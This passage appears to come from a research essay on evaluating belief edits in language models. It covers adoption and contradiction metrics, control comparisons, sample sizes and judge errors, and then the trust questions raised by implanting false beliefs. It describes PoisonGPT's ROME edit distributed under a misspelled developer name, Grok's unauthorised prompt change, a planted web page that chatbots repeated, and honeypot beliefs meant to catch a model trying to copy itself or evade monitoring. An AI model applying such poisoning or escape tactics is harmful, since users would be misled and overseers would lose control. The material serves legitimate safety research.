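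Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on negated questions in all four datasets. This is too strong, because on one dataset the edited Llama models gave the new answer to at most 8.2 per cent of negated prompts. Their main results also leave out unedited models, which might ignore the word "not" just as often as edited ones do. Negated questions are still worth asking, provided that the evaluator also tests the unedited model on them.

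### Four ways of asking

The evaluator should test the edited belief with direct questions, in a practical task, and under challenge. Slocum and colleagues' belief-depth tests offer examples of suitable tasks. For the challenge, Sutradhar and Roger use a fixed script in which the user asks whether the claim is accurate, then says that it contradicts reliable sources, and finally says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model counts as holding the belief only if it asserts the claim at the start and still asserts it after both objections.

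The fourth way is to ask each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model can't stay consistent just by reading its earlier answers. Asking the same questions in a single conversation as well shows how many contradictions disappear when the model can see those answers. If the edit uses steering, the steering vector has to stay on throughout the test.

### Six measures

| Measure | Definition |
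|---|---|
| Adoption rate | Answers that use the new fact, divided by all answers |
| Contradiction rate | Linked pairs of answers that cannot both be true, divided by all linked pairs |
| Incoherence | Average distance of P(A) + P(not A) from 1 |
| Change on fixed facts | Answers that were right before the edit and are wrong after it, divided by all that were right before |
| Probe gap | Average difference between a truth probe's probability for a claim and how often the model asserts it |
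| Calibration error | Average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy |

The denominator of the adoption rate has to include refusals and unclear answers. Slocum and colleagues leave both out, which can distort comparisons. On some questions about events after the knowledge cutoff, the original model declined to answer about 50 per cent of the time and the SDF model about 20 per cent. Suppose each model is asked 100 such questions, and 40 of the original model's 50 answers and 70 of the SDF model's 80 fit the false claim. The rates are 80 and 88 per cent if refusals are left out, so the edit seems to have had little effect, but 40 and 70 per cent if they are counted.

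To measure contradictions, the evaluator links questions whose answers depend on each other under the description, such as Australia's capital and the location of its parliament. A pair counts as contradictory if the description rules out the combination. The rate depends on how often the model adopts the edit. If the model gives the new answer to each question with probability a, independently, the share of pairs with one new and one old answer is

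2a(1 − a).

This is 50 per cent when a is 0.5 and 9.5 per cent when a is 0.95. An edit that hardly works can therefore look more consistent than one that usually works, so the evaluator should always report the two rates together. A model that declines half the questions also has fewer chances to contradict itself, so the evaluator should count pairs with a refusal separately.

A single answer can also contradict itself. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a language model to find answers that assert the edited fact, then explicitly deny it and never return to it. It does not count answers that repeat the fact without denying it.

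For fixed facts, counting the answers that change is better than comparing total scores, because gains can cancel losses in a total score. If the evaluator keeps only questions that the unedited model answered correctly, some of those answers will have been lucky, and a few will change on a second run even without an edit. The unedited model therefore has to answer the selected questions again to provide a fair baseline.

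The probe gap is

G = (1/N) Σᵢ |pᵢ − aᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the truth probe's probability that claim i is true and aᵢ is the share of repeated answers that assert it. If a model names Sydney 95 per cent of the time while the probe gives "Sydney is the capital" a probability of 0.2, the gap for that claim is 0.75. This suggests that only the assertion has changed. Since probes make mistakes of their own, what matters is how much larger the gap is than in the unedited model.

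To measure calibration, the evaluator sorts answers into groups by confidence and calculates

E = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. For the fixed and unrelated facts, accuracy means agreement with reality. For the target and its consequences, it means agreement with the description, and mixing the two standards in one score would make the result meaningless. The evaluator should also count how often the model cites a source that neither its training nor its prompt supplied.

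### Testing whether probabilities fit together

A model might give the claim "Sydney is the capital" a probability of 0.7 and its negation a probability of 0.6. The incoherence of this pair is

|P(A) + P(not A) − 1| = |0.7 + 0.6 − 1| = 0.3.

This number also has a meaning in terms of bets. Suppose someone uses the model's probabilities as fair prices and buys two tickets, one that pays 1 if the claim is true and one that pays 1 if it is false. The tickets cost 1.3 in total and only one of them pays out, so the buyer loses 0.3 whether or not the claim is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

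*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test, because anyone can enlarge the loss by raising the stakes. Fixing the stake at 1, as above, makes the size of the loss usable. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's forecasts on many related events. They find that irrelevant details in the prompt can make incoherence about ten times larger. An edited model and its comparisons therefore need identical prompts, except for any claim deliberately added to a comparison's prompt.

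Unedited models are often quite incoherent. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked an unedited Qwen model with 27 billion parameters about 480 pairs of statements and negations. The average incoherence was 0.293 when they used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out. With the next-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. An evaluator who measured incoherence only after an edit, and found 0.29, might blame the edit for incoherence the model already had.

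The evaluator should record both the probability the model assigns to an answer and the confidence it expresses in words. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit could raise the first without changing the second. It is unclear which better represents what the model believes.

Part of any incoherence is random, because a model can give different probabilities when asked again. Li and colleagues estimate this part for Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, by asking everything twice. If s and s′ are the two probabilities for a statement, and n and n′ are those for its negation, the noise for that pair is

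|(s − s′) + (n − n′)| / √2.

Jev's average incoherence, 0.064, was about five times its average noise, so most of it was not random. The same comparison would show whether a small increase in incoherence after an edit is worth investigating.

Low incoherence is not always good news. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0.5 has an incoherence of zero, so an edit that destroyed its knowledge could look like an improvement. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes a method for finding beliefs in a model's activations that deals with this by minimising

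(q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)²,

where q and q′ are the probabilities that a probe gives a claim and its negation. The second part penalises indecision: it is 0.25 when both are 0.5, and only 0.01 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. An evaluator can report the two parts separately. Neither measures calibration, because a model can be coherent, decisive and wrong.

### What each comparison rules out

A rise in contradictions after an edit could have several causes. Four comparisons help separate them.

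| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | The behaviour was already there | What part of the edit caused the change |
| Random vector of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would do the same | Whether the vector also carries tone, caution or another concept |
| Prompt stating the same claim | The claim alone produces the effect, however the model receives it | Whether the model believes the prompt |
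| Edit that implants a true fact | Any working edit would do the same | Which feature of the false claim caused the difference |

A baseline from the unedited model is useful even for the adoption rate. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* points out that unedited models often give high scores to the answers an edit is supposed to produce.

The random vector is a control only for steering. For a weight edit, the control is a random change of equal size to the same matrices. For SDF, it is a model trained for just as long on ordinary documents.

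If a prompted model also places parliament in Canberra, the evaluator may have written an ambiguous description, or the model may be bad at working out consequences. Neither would be a side effect of steering. If only the steered model does so, steering is the more likely cause.

The true-fact edit is the hardest comparison to build. A vector that favours "Canberra" would change almost nothing, because the model already gives that answer. The fact should be true but unknown to the model, such as a change of capital after its knowledge cutoff, and the edit should reach the same adoption rate as the false one. If both edits increase contradictions equally, falsehood is probably not the cause. Published work offers partial precedents for this comparison. Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts as a control for their probes, and Sutradhar and Roger paired every false fact with a true counterpart.

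### When a belief score measures obedience

A high adoption rate doesn't prove belief, because a model may adopt a claim when told to. One experiment showed this with the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its sugar. The experimenter fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 10,000 synthetic documents and scored it on four measures from the original SDF work of April 2025, with 50 questions per measure.

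| Measure | What the model does | Score after SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, true answer missing | Picks from options that include the false claim | About 60% |
| Multiple choice, true answer present | Picks between the false claim and the truth | About 48% |
| Open question | Writes about the subject freely | About 78% |
| Open comparison | Reads both versions and reasons about which is true | About 52% |

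The experimenter then put the false claim in the original model's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The prompted model scored well only on multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer. On those questions, a model that is only following its prompt has no better option, so a high score is weak evidence of belief.

A direct instruction was far more effective. When the system prompt told the original model to pretend the claim was true, the model scored 100 per cent on all four measures. The scores stayed at or near 100 per cent when the prompt also stated the true fact or warned that the model had been fine-tuned on something false. No one would say that this model believed honey spoils quickly, yet it scored higher than the fine-tuned model on every measure.

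An evaluator can avoid this mistake by not telling the model to pretend. However, a model may treat a flat statement of an implausible fact, or perhaps a steering vector, as a hint to play along, and these scores would not reveal it. A developer who tries many editing methods and keeps the one with the highest score could therefore select for obedience. A prompt that tells the model to pretend is a useful fifth comparison. If it scores as high as the edit on a measure, a high score on that measure is not evidence of belief.

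A stronger test puts the claim in conflict with another goal, such as avoiding harm. The experimenter who tested the honey claim trained a model to treat bleach as a sports drink, then questioned it as a user who planned to drink some. No version of the model endorsed the plan often. The version prompted to pretend scored highest, at about 20 per cent. The fine-tuned model also did badly on ordinary open questions about bleach, so the training had probably failed.

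A claim that is harmless by itself but matters in a particular situation may work better. With the Australian edit, a user could say that they will lose a court case unless they deliver a document to parliament tonight, and ask which city to fly to. The result still isn't conclusive, because models can also cause harm while playing a role. In an informal trial, DeepSeek's R1 complied with a harmful request even though its reasoning had described the setting as fictional.

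Testers can detect some cases where a model is merely obeying its prompt by scoring whether it follows a claim separately from whether it cites the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept facts in its prompt, and it followed new facts about 90 per cent of the time. However, it followed them without naming the prompt as its source in at most 20 per cent of cases. In other models, they used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt. They acknowledge that this may only have taught the models to stop mentioning it. Developers who train a model on a measure therefore need a different one to test it.

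### How many question pairs are enough

Suppose the unedited model contradicts itself on 4 per cent of linked pairs, and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 10 per cent. The evaluator accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance, known as the power, of detecting a rise of this size. For two separate groups of independent question pairs, the number needed in each group is approximately

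n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and z₂ = 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. This gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.06² = 7.84 × 0.1284 / 0.0036 ≈ 280.

With 280 pairs per arm, the evaluator would expect about 11 contradictions from the unedited model and 28 from the edited one. Testing the edited model and four comparison arms would take 1,400 pairs, or 2,800 answers, for each way of asking.

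Asking the edited and unedited models the same pairs can reduce the number of pairs needed, because some pairs produce contradictions in both models. Suppose 2 per cent of pairs produce a contradiction in both models, 2 per cent only in the unedited model and 8 per cent only in the edited one. The contradiction rates are still 4 per cent before the edit and 10 per cent after it, but a statistical test for matched answers needs only about 216 pairs.

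Correlated questions have the opposite effect. If an evaluator tests an editing method on many facts, with m question pairs about each, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results for the same fact. With ten pairs per fact and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the evaluator needs 784 pairs, spread over about 79 facts. Writing 280 questions about Sydney can show whether that one edit causes contradictions. It can't show whether the method usually does.

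### Testing many behaviours at once

An evaluator will usually want to check more than contradictions. If the edit changes nothing and the evaluator tests 67 independent behaviours, the number on Ong and colleagues' list, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁶⁷ ≈ 97 per cent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each behaviour is then about 0.075 per cent, which raises z₁ from 1.96 to about 3.37. Detecting the same rise from 4 to 10 per cent now takes about 630 pairs per arm. An evaluator who applied the correction but kept only 280 pairs per arm would detect the rise only about 28 per cent of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Ong and colleagues used, is less strict when many effects are real.

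A less demanding plan is to name one main measure in advance, such as the contradiction rate, and test it at the full 5 per cent significance level. The evaluator can treat all other measures as exploratory, then retest the strongest results on new questions.

A result of "no significant side effects" means little unless the report also gives the smallest effect the test could have detected. Ong and colleagues report that their design could typically detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale, about half the size of their median significant side effect. A test with 280 pairs per arm could easily miss a rise in contradictions from 4 to 6 per cent.

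### Errors by model judges

Tens of thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so a language model usually has to judge them. In Slocum and colleagues' method, which Sutradhar and Roger also use, the judge receives descriptions of the true world and the false one, without labels showing which is real. It then classifies each answer as fitting the false world, the true one or neither clearly. Leaving out the labels makes it harder for the judge to favour the truth. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* addresses this bias more directly, by instructing its judge not to override the reference answers with real-world facts.

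Even random mistakes by the judge make side effects harder to find. Suppose a judge misses 10 per cent of contradictions and wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of consistent pairs. True rates of 4 and 10 per cent then appear as

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4 per cent and 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 13.5 per cent.

The difference shrinks from 6 points to 5.1, and the false reports add noise. Detecting the difference takes about 585 pairs per arm, more than twice as many as with a perfect judge.

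The judge's mistakes are worse when they differ between the models, because they can make an edit appear to have a side effect it doesn't have. For example, a judge might report more contradictions in steered text only because its style is odd. The evaluator should hide which model wrote each answer and have people check a random sample from every arm. The evaluator also has to check how well the judge agrees with people on each measure, not just overall. In Ong and colleagues' study, the correlation between the judge and a human rater ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, depending on the behaviour.

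The wording of a question can also lead the judge to misclassify an answer. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's tests, the prompt stated that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015. The user then asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python, "based on this account". The model repeated that phrase in its reasoning and answered 11. The judge decided that the model believed the claim and had not cited the prompt, although the user had asked it to take the account as given. Tests of belief should avoid such wording.

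### Choosing the steering strength

The evaluator cannot calculate the right steering strength in advance and has to find it through trials. *What Can We Actually Steer?* tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well steering worked and the distance between the positive and negative examples' activations.

Ong and colleagues accept a steering strength only if every sampled answer passes two checks. The answer's perplexity under the unsteered model may rise by at most 20 per cent, and at least 30 per cent of its content must be unique, which catches repetition. The widest accepted ranges were −0.06 to 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B and −0.8 to 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a strength that is safe in one model may not be safe in another. These checks detect broken text but not contradictions, and for a belief edit they should only set the upper limit on strength.

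The evaluator should test several strengths within the usable range and report adoption and side effects at each. Testing only one strength can miss a trade-off, because contradictions may rise and then fall as more questions switch to the new answer. To recommend one strength, the evaluator should choose it using one set of questions and measure its side effects on another. Using the same questions for both favours a strength that did well on them by luck.

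The test needs several random vectors, each with the same strength as the real one. If the real vector is no different from 19 random ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing the most contradictions. If it does produce the most, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. Two belief edits can have very different adoption rates at the same strength, so an evaluator comparing them should match their adoption rates instead of their strengths, and then compare the side effects.

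## What altered beliefs mean for trust

Testing a belief edit properly requires access to the model and the ability to switch the edit on and off. Users have neither, and auditors have only the access the provider allows. The model itself is least able to do this testing, because its developer controls its training, prompts and activations.

### Corrections, experiments and deception

Whether a belief edit damages trust depends on its purpose. A provider might edit a model that still names a former prime minister as the current one, which leaves users better informed if the edit has no serious side effects. A researcher might teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F to study how beliefs form. This misleads nobody as long as the model stays in the laboratory. But if a provider secretly changes what its model tells the public about an election, it misleads everyone who relies on the answer.

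Outsiders can find it hard to tell these purposes apart. A provider can call a falsehood a correction, so its record of each correction should include the old claim, the new claim and the evidence for the change. Experimental models can also reach the public.

### Altered models in public use

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to make the open model GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of the original developer's name, EleutherAI. In their hypothetical scenario, a school downloads the model to teach history.

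The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit, but a test of toxic language was unlikely to detect a changed fact about the Moon. The score also cannot show that the edit left other facts unaffected, as they claim. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME often disturbed other facts about the edited subject.

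Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that people downloaded PoisonGPT more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it. The download page warned that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research, but did not mention the false fact edited into the model. Huynh believed the people who downloaded it knew what it was. The experiment therefore showed that someone could distribute an edited model under a misleading name, but not that the model deceived anyone.

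A later case reached many more people. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident in February.

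Grok's case involved a prompt, not steering or a weight edit, and nobody has shown that Grok represented the claims as true. Users could easily notice the change because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. If it had made the claims only when asked about South Africa, the change might have lasted longer. It was also hard to tell what else the change affected. Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and The Decoder noted that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

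Chatbots can also spread a planted falsehood when nobody has altered the model. In February 2026, a BBC journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the best hot dog eater among technology reporters, based on a nonexistent championship. SoylentNews' repost of his article, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, describes how ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated the claim, and The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that this took less than 24 hours. The tools took the claim from a web search, so restoring an earlier version of the model would not have helped.

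Sometimes even the provider might not know about the tampering. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that attackers can make AI models give false answers by hacking the hardware the models run on.

### What an answer is worth to a user

A user who suspects an alteration can still learn something from a model's answer. Suppose an unaltered model answers a certain kind of question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the user sees a 10 per cent chance that someone has altered the answer to this one. If altered answers are always false, the answer has a

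0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent

chance of being right. Asking the same model again adds little, because an altered model will usually repeat itself.

Asking another company's model helps more. If the second model is just as reliable and its errors have nothing to do with the first model's, both are right with probability 0.855², or 73.1 per cent, and both are wrong with probability 0.145², or 2.1 per cent. When the two agree, they are therefore right at least

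0.731 / (0.731 + 0.021) ≈ 97 per cent

of the time. But errors are often related. ChatGPT and Google's tools agreed about the hot dogs because both had relied on the same false page. Checking an original source is safer than collecting answers from several chatbots.

The 10 per cent figure is also invented, and the real risk must vary from question to question. A provider has more reason to change its model's answers about its own products, its competitors or a government that regulates it than about the boiling point of water. High average accuracy is therefore little reassurance about the model's answers on those subjects.

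### What disclosure should include

To help users decide which answers to check, a provider that changes a model's beliefs would have to name the affected subject, give the old and new claims, and explain why it made the change. A general notice that the model "may contain modifications" would not be enough. The provider should also list the dates and products affected, and any side effects found in testing. For steering, it should state which prompts activate the vector, since two users may receive different answers from the same model.

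After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change. This addresses prompt edits like the one that caused the incident. However, readers can't tell from a published prompt alone whether Grok is using it, or whether the model has also been altered with a steering vector or edited weights.

Full disclosure would defeat the purpose of some edits. If a developer replaces a model's knowledge of how to make a biological weapon with false instructions, publishing the false claims would show an attacker what to ignore. The developer could instead announce that some answers on the subject are deliberately false. That would warn legitimate researchers, but they might still act on a wrong answer about a neighbouring subject, especially since SDF can damage unrelated beliefs. A refusal would be safer for them because they would know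 to look elsewhere, but a false answer may waste an attacker's time.

### What records an auditor needs

An auditor might test a model in March, and the provider might add a steering vector in April. To confirm that the March results still apply, the auditor needs to know exactly what the provider is running.

| Record | What it helps the auditor check |
|---|---|
| Model version, with a hash of its weights | Whether anyone has edited or retrained it |
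| System prompt and connected tools | Whether its instructions or sources have changed |
| Active interventions, with each vector, layer, position, strength and trigger | Whether the steering is the same as in the test |
| Software and settings | Whether the code applies an unlisted intervention |
| Test questions, results and dates | Which configuration the results describe |
| Log of changes, with reasons and approvals | Who made a change, and for what purpose |

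A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure calculates from a file. Changing even one weight will almost certainly produce a different hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that two files are identical. But a steered model would pass a check of the weights alone, so the auditor needs a hash of the whole configuration:

H = hash(weights, prompt, vectors, software, settings).

Even this shows only that the provider has the right files, not that it uses them to answer the public. One check is to send the same prompts to the public service and to a reference copy, then compare the answers. If an alteration affects a fraction f of prompts, n random prompts will all miss it with probability

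(1 − f)ⁿ.

If an edit affects one prompt in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including an affected one. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find an edit to a single fact. If the auditor suspects that someone has altered the model's beliefs about Australia's capital, a few dozen questions on that subject could be enough.

Records of how a model was made would help too. Huynh and Hardouin point out that retraining a large model to verify it is unrealistic, because of the cost and because randomness in hardware and software leads to different weights. Their company, Mithril Security, was developing AICert, a tool to link a model cryptographically to its training data and code. According to Vice, Hugging Face agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue, but observed that Mithril's framing also advertised its product.

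A certificate of this kind could reveal that someone had edited a model after training, but it would not show that the training data was true. A model trained on SDF documents about Fibonacci ratios in financial markets could have an accurate certificate, so an auditor would still need to read the data or test the model's beliefs.

### Why a developer might deceive its own model

"Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning" (April 2025) suggests several ways false beliefs could make AI safer. The first is to replace hazardous knowledge. In the paper's tests, models trained on false information about dangerous subjects almost always gave that information instead of what they had known before, even when users tried to get around the models' safeguards. This may be more reliable than erasing the knowledge, because an attacker who recovers an answer cannot easily tell whether it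 is the original one.

False beliefs could also expose a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer didn't intend. A developer might implant the belief that a certain file would let the model copy itself undetected. A model that wasn't trying to escape would have little reason to open the file, so opening it would be a warning sign. Researchers demonstrated the general idea in a simple setting, where implanted beliefs led models with harmful goals to take actions that were easier to detect.

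A third use is to limit what a misaligned model can do. A model with false beliefs about the developer's security and monitoring would find it harder to plan around those measures. Supporters of this research argue that a method could be valuable even if it works only on moderately capable models, and that researchers can measure and improve it now.

All of these uses require the model to keep the belief after scrutinising it. Slocum and colleagues found that models often kept plausible beliefs but could reject claims that contradicted basic knowledge. In a stricter proposed test, a researcher would implant 100 false facts, train the model to tell 50 of them from true ones, and check whether it could then recognise the other 50. If it still failed, that would be better evidence that a more capable model could not find the falsehoods just by trying harder. The researcher who suggested this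 test thought the models in the April experiments would not meet its standard.

### The cost to the model's trust

Critics replied that deceiving models would create an adversarial relationship, make the models paranoid and distressed, and produce brittle beliefs. One critic compared such a model to a Soviet party member who repeats the official newspaper's claims when required but doesn't fully believe them.

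One defender of the method replied to the charge of brittleness that the models still gave the implanted answers when researchers told them about SDF and asked for the truth. This is a good reply for the plausible facts and models tested so far, but it doesn't settle what would happen with more capable models, which may be better at noticing conflicts in what they have learned.

The objection about trust doesn't depend on brittleness. A developer may one day need its model to believe a true statement, such as an offer of something the model wants in return for revealing its goals. Suppose the model behaves like an agent weighing costs and benefits. If revealing its goals costs it C and the promised reward is worth B, it should accept only when

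pB > C,

where p is the probability that the offer is genuine. If 99 out of 100 such offers are tests with no reward, p is 0.01, and the reward must be worth more than 100 times the cost. A developer known to implant beliefs also gives the model a reason to doubt its own estimate of p.

Critics accept that models already learn from a lot of false text on the internet. They argue that fine-tuning is different because the developer chooses the material, which makes it one of the closest things a model has to trusted instruction. The findings of *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) strengthen this argument. Training models on synthetic documents about their own specification, which describes how the developer wants them to behave, affected which values the models took from later training. If a developer uses similar documents to implant falsehoods, a model that learns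 of this has a reason to doubt the truthful ones too.

Nobody in this debate measured a loss of trust, so its size is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by teaching one group of models that their developer implants false beliefs, then comparing how often those models and a control group accept true statements and genuine offers from the developer.

### Research models and announced deception

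Defenders of SDF offered two ways to limit the damage. The first is to use it mainly on research models and only cautiously on models the public uses. This confines any direct harm to fewer copies of a model, but it protects trust only if a deployed model can tell that it isn't a research model. Safety experiments often imitate ordinary use as closely as possible, so a deployed model may be unable to tell, as Baek and colleagues' results suggest. One defender acknowledged that deceiving models in research could therefore make deployed models less trusting.

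The second option is to tell the model that some of its beliefs are false without saying which ones. The defender compared this to a virology professor who warns students on the first day that the course contains some false information, included to hinder anyone who wants to make a weapon. Most students would probably still trust the professor on other matters. The critic replied that telling a model "we sometimes lie to you" during training shows it that even its most trusted source of information is unreliable, and could lead it to doubt everything.

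The professor comparison works best when the warning is narrow. If a developer says it has given a model false information only about dangerous virology, the model has little reason to doubt what it learns about cooking. A warning that some of the model's beliefs about its own situation are false is much broader, because those beliefs help it judge whether any offer or instruction is genuine.

### Reserving some statements for honesty

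Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* takes a middle position. It accepts giving AIs false information about dangerous subjects, deceiving them about security measures, and running artificial tests, but argues that developers should protect their ability to make credible offers. It proposes three policies that developers could combine.

The first is never to deceive a model about deals. This would rule out testing a model with a fake offer of payment for revealing its goals. Redwood Research criticises an experiment in an earlier study of models with hidden behaviour because the researchers offered the model a deal and did not honour it when the model confessed. It prefers a later experiment with Claude, in which the researchers kept their main commitments, although their original prompt contained false statements about how Anthropic trained its models.

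The second policy is to reserve a string of text for honest statements. The developer would teach the model what the string means and remove it from users' messages so that nobody else could use it. The third is to compensate models for harm they suffer by helping the developer, especially if they acted on false information. To make this possible later, the developer would keep the models' weights and, ideally, the relevant conversations.

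Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these ideas into rules for a company. Only designated administrators could use the honesty tags, and the company would log every known use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report each quarter, and the company would report on compliance in its model cards. The draft allows false statements between the tags in pre-training data. It also allows them when the company tests a model that must withstand any input, but only if it has trained that model not to trust the tags.

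The tags help a model decide which text to trust, but they don't cover steering, where a vector can alter its beliefs without adding any text. A model may not be able to examine an inserted belief as it would a claim in its prompt. A vector could even make it believe that it had seen an honesty tag. Redwood Research would apply the same limits to steering as to false statements, while allowing any technique that makes a model believe something true. Forethought tentatively suggests a similar rule but describes itself as "very confused and uncertain" about it.

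A company could close part of this gap by logging every steering vector as well as every use of the tags. The log would also help an outside auditor check what users are being told. The model would have to rely on the company's account of what the log contains, unless it could verify the record through a channel the company did not control.

### What Anthropic promises Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its models to have, and also addresses Anthropic's honesty towards them. Anthropic calls the constitution a sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation and Anthropic's motives. It also says it will try to tell Claude what Claude needs to know about its situation.

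Anthropic also writes that it cares about being honest with Claude but must balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios when a real test would be dangerous or impractical. At the least, it hopes to find ways to help Claude "trust us when it counts". This is not a promise never to implant a false belief, and Anthropic doesn't specify in this passage when trust counts. It expects more from Claude, asking it not to deceive Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, or Claude's users. Anthropic acknowledges important asymmetries of information and power between itself and Claude.

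The constitution mentions steering Claude "via direct intervention on its internal cognition" as a question of welfare, not honesty. Anthropic writes that it will try to be thoughtful about how steering and other choices affect Claude's wellbeing, if Claude has any. It has also committed to preserving the weights of the models it deploys, except in extreme cases. Keeping the weights would make it more feasible to compensate models later, as Redwood Research proposes.

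Anthropic used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief that it was being tested. Redwood Research's rules would probably allow this, because the purpose was to test the model's behaviour, not to make it an offer. The constitution's exception for artificial scenarios seems to cover it too. Using the same steering vector to persuade a model that a fake offer was real would break Redwood Research's rules, but the constitution's wording leaves it unclear whether that would be allowed.
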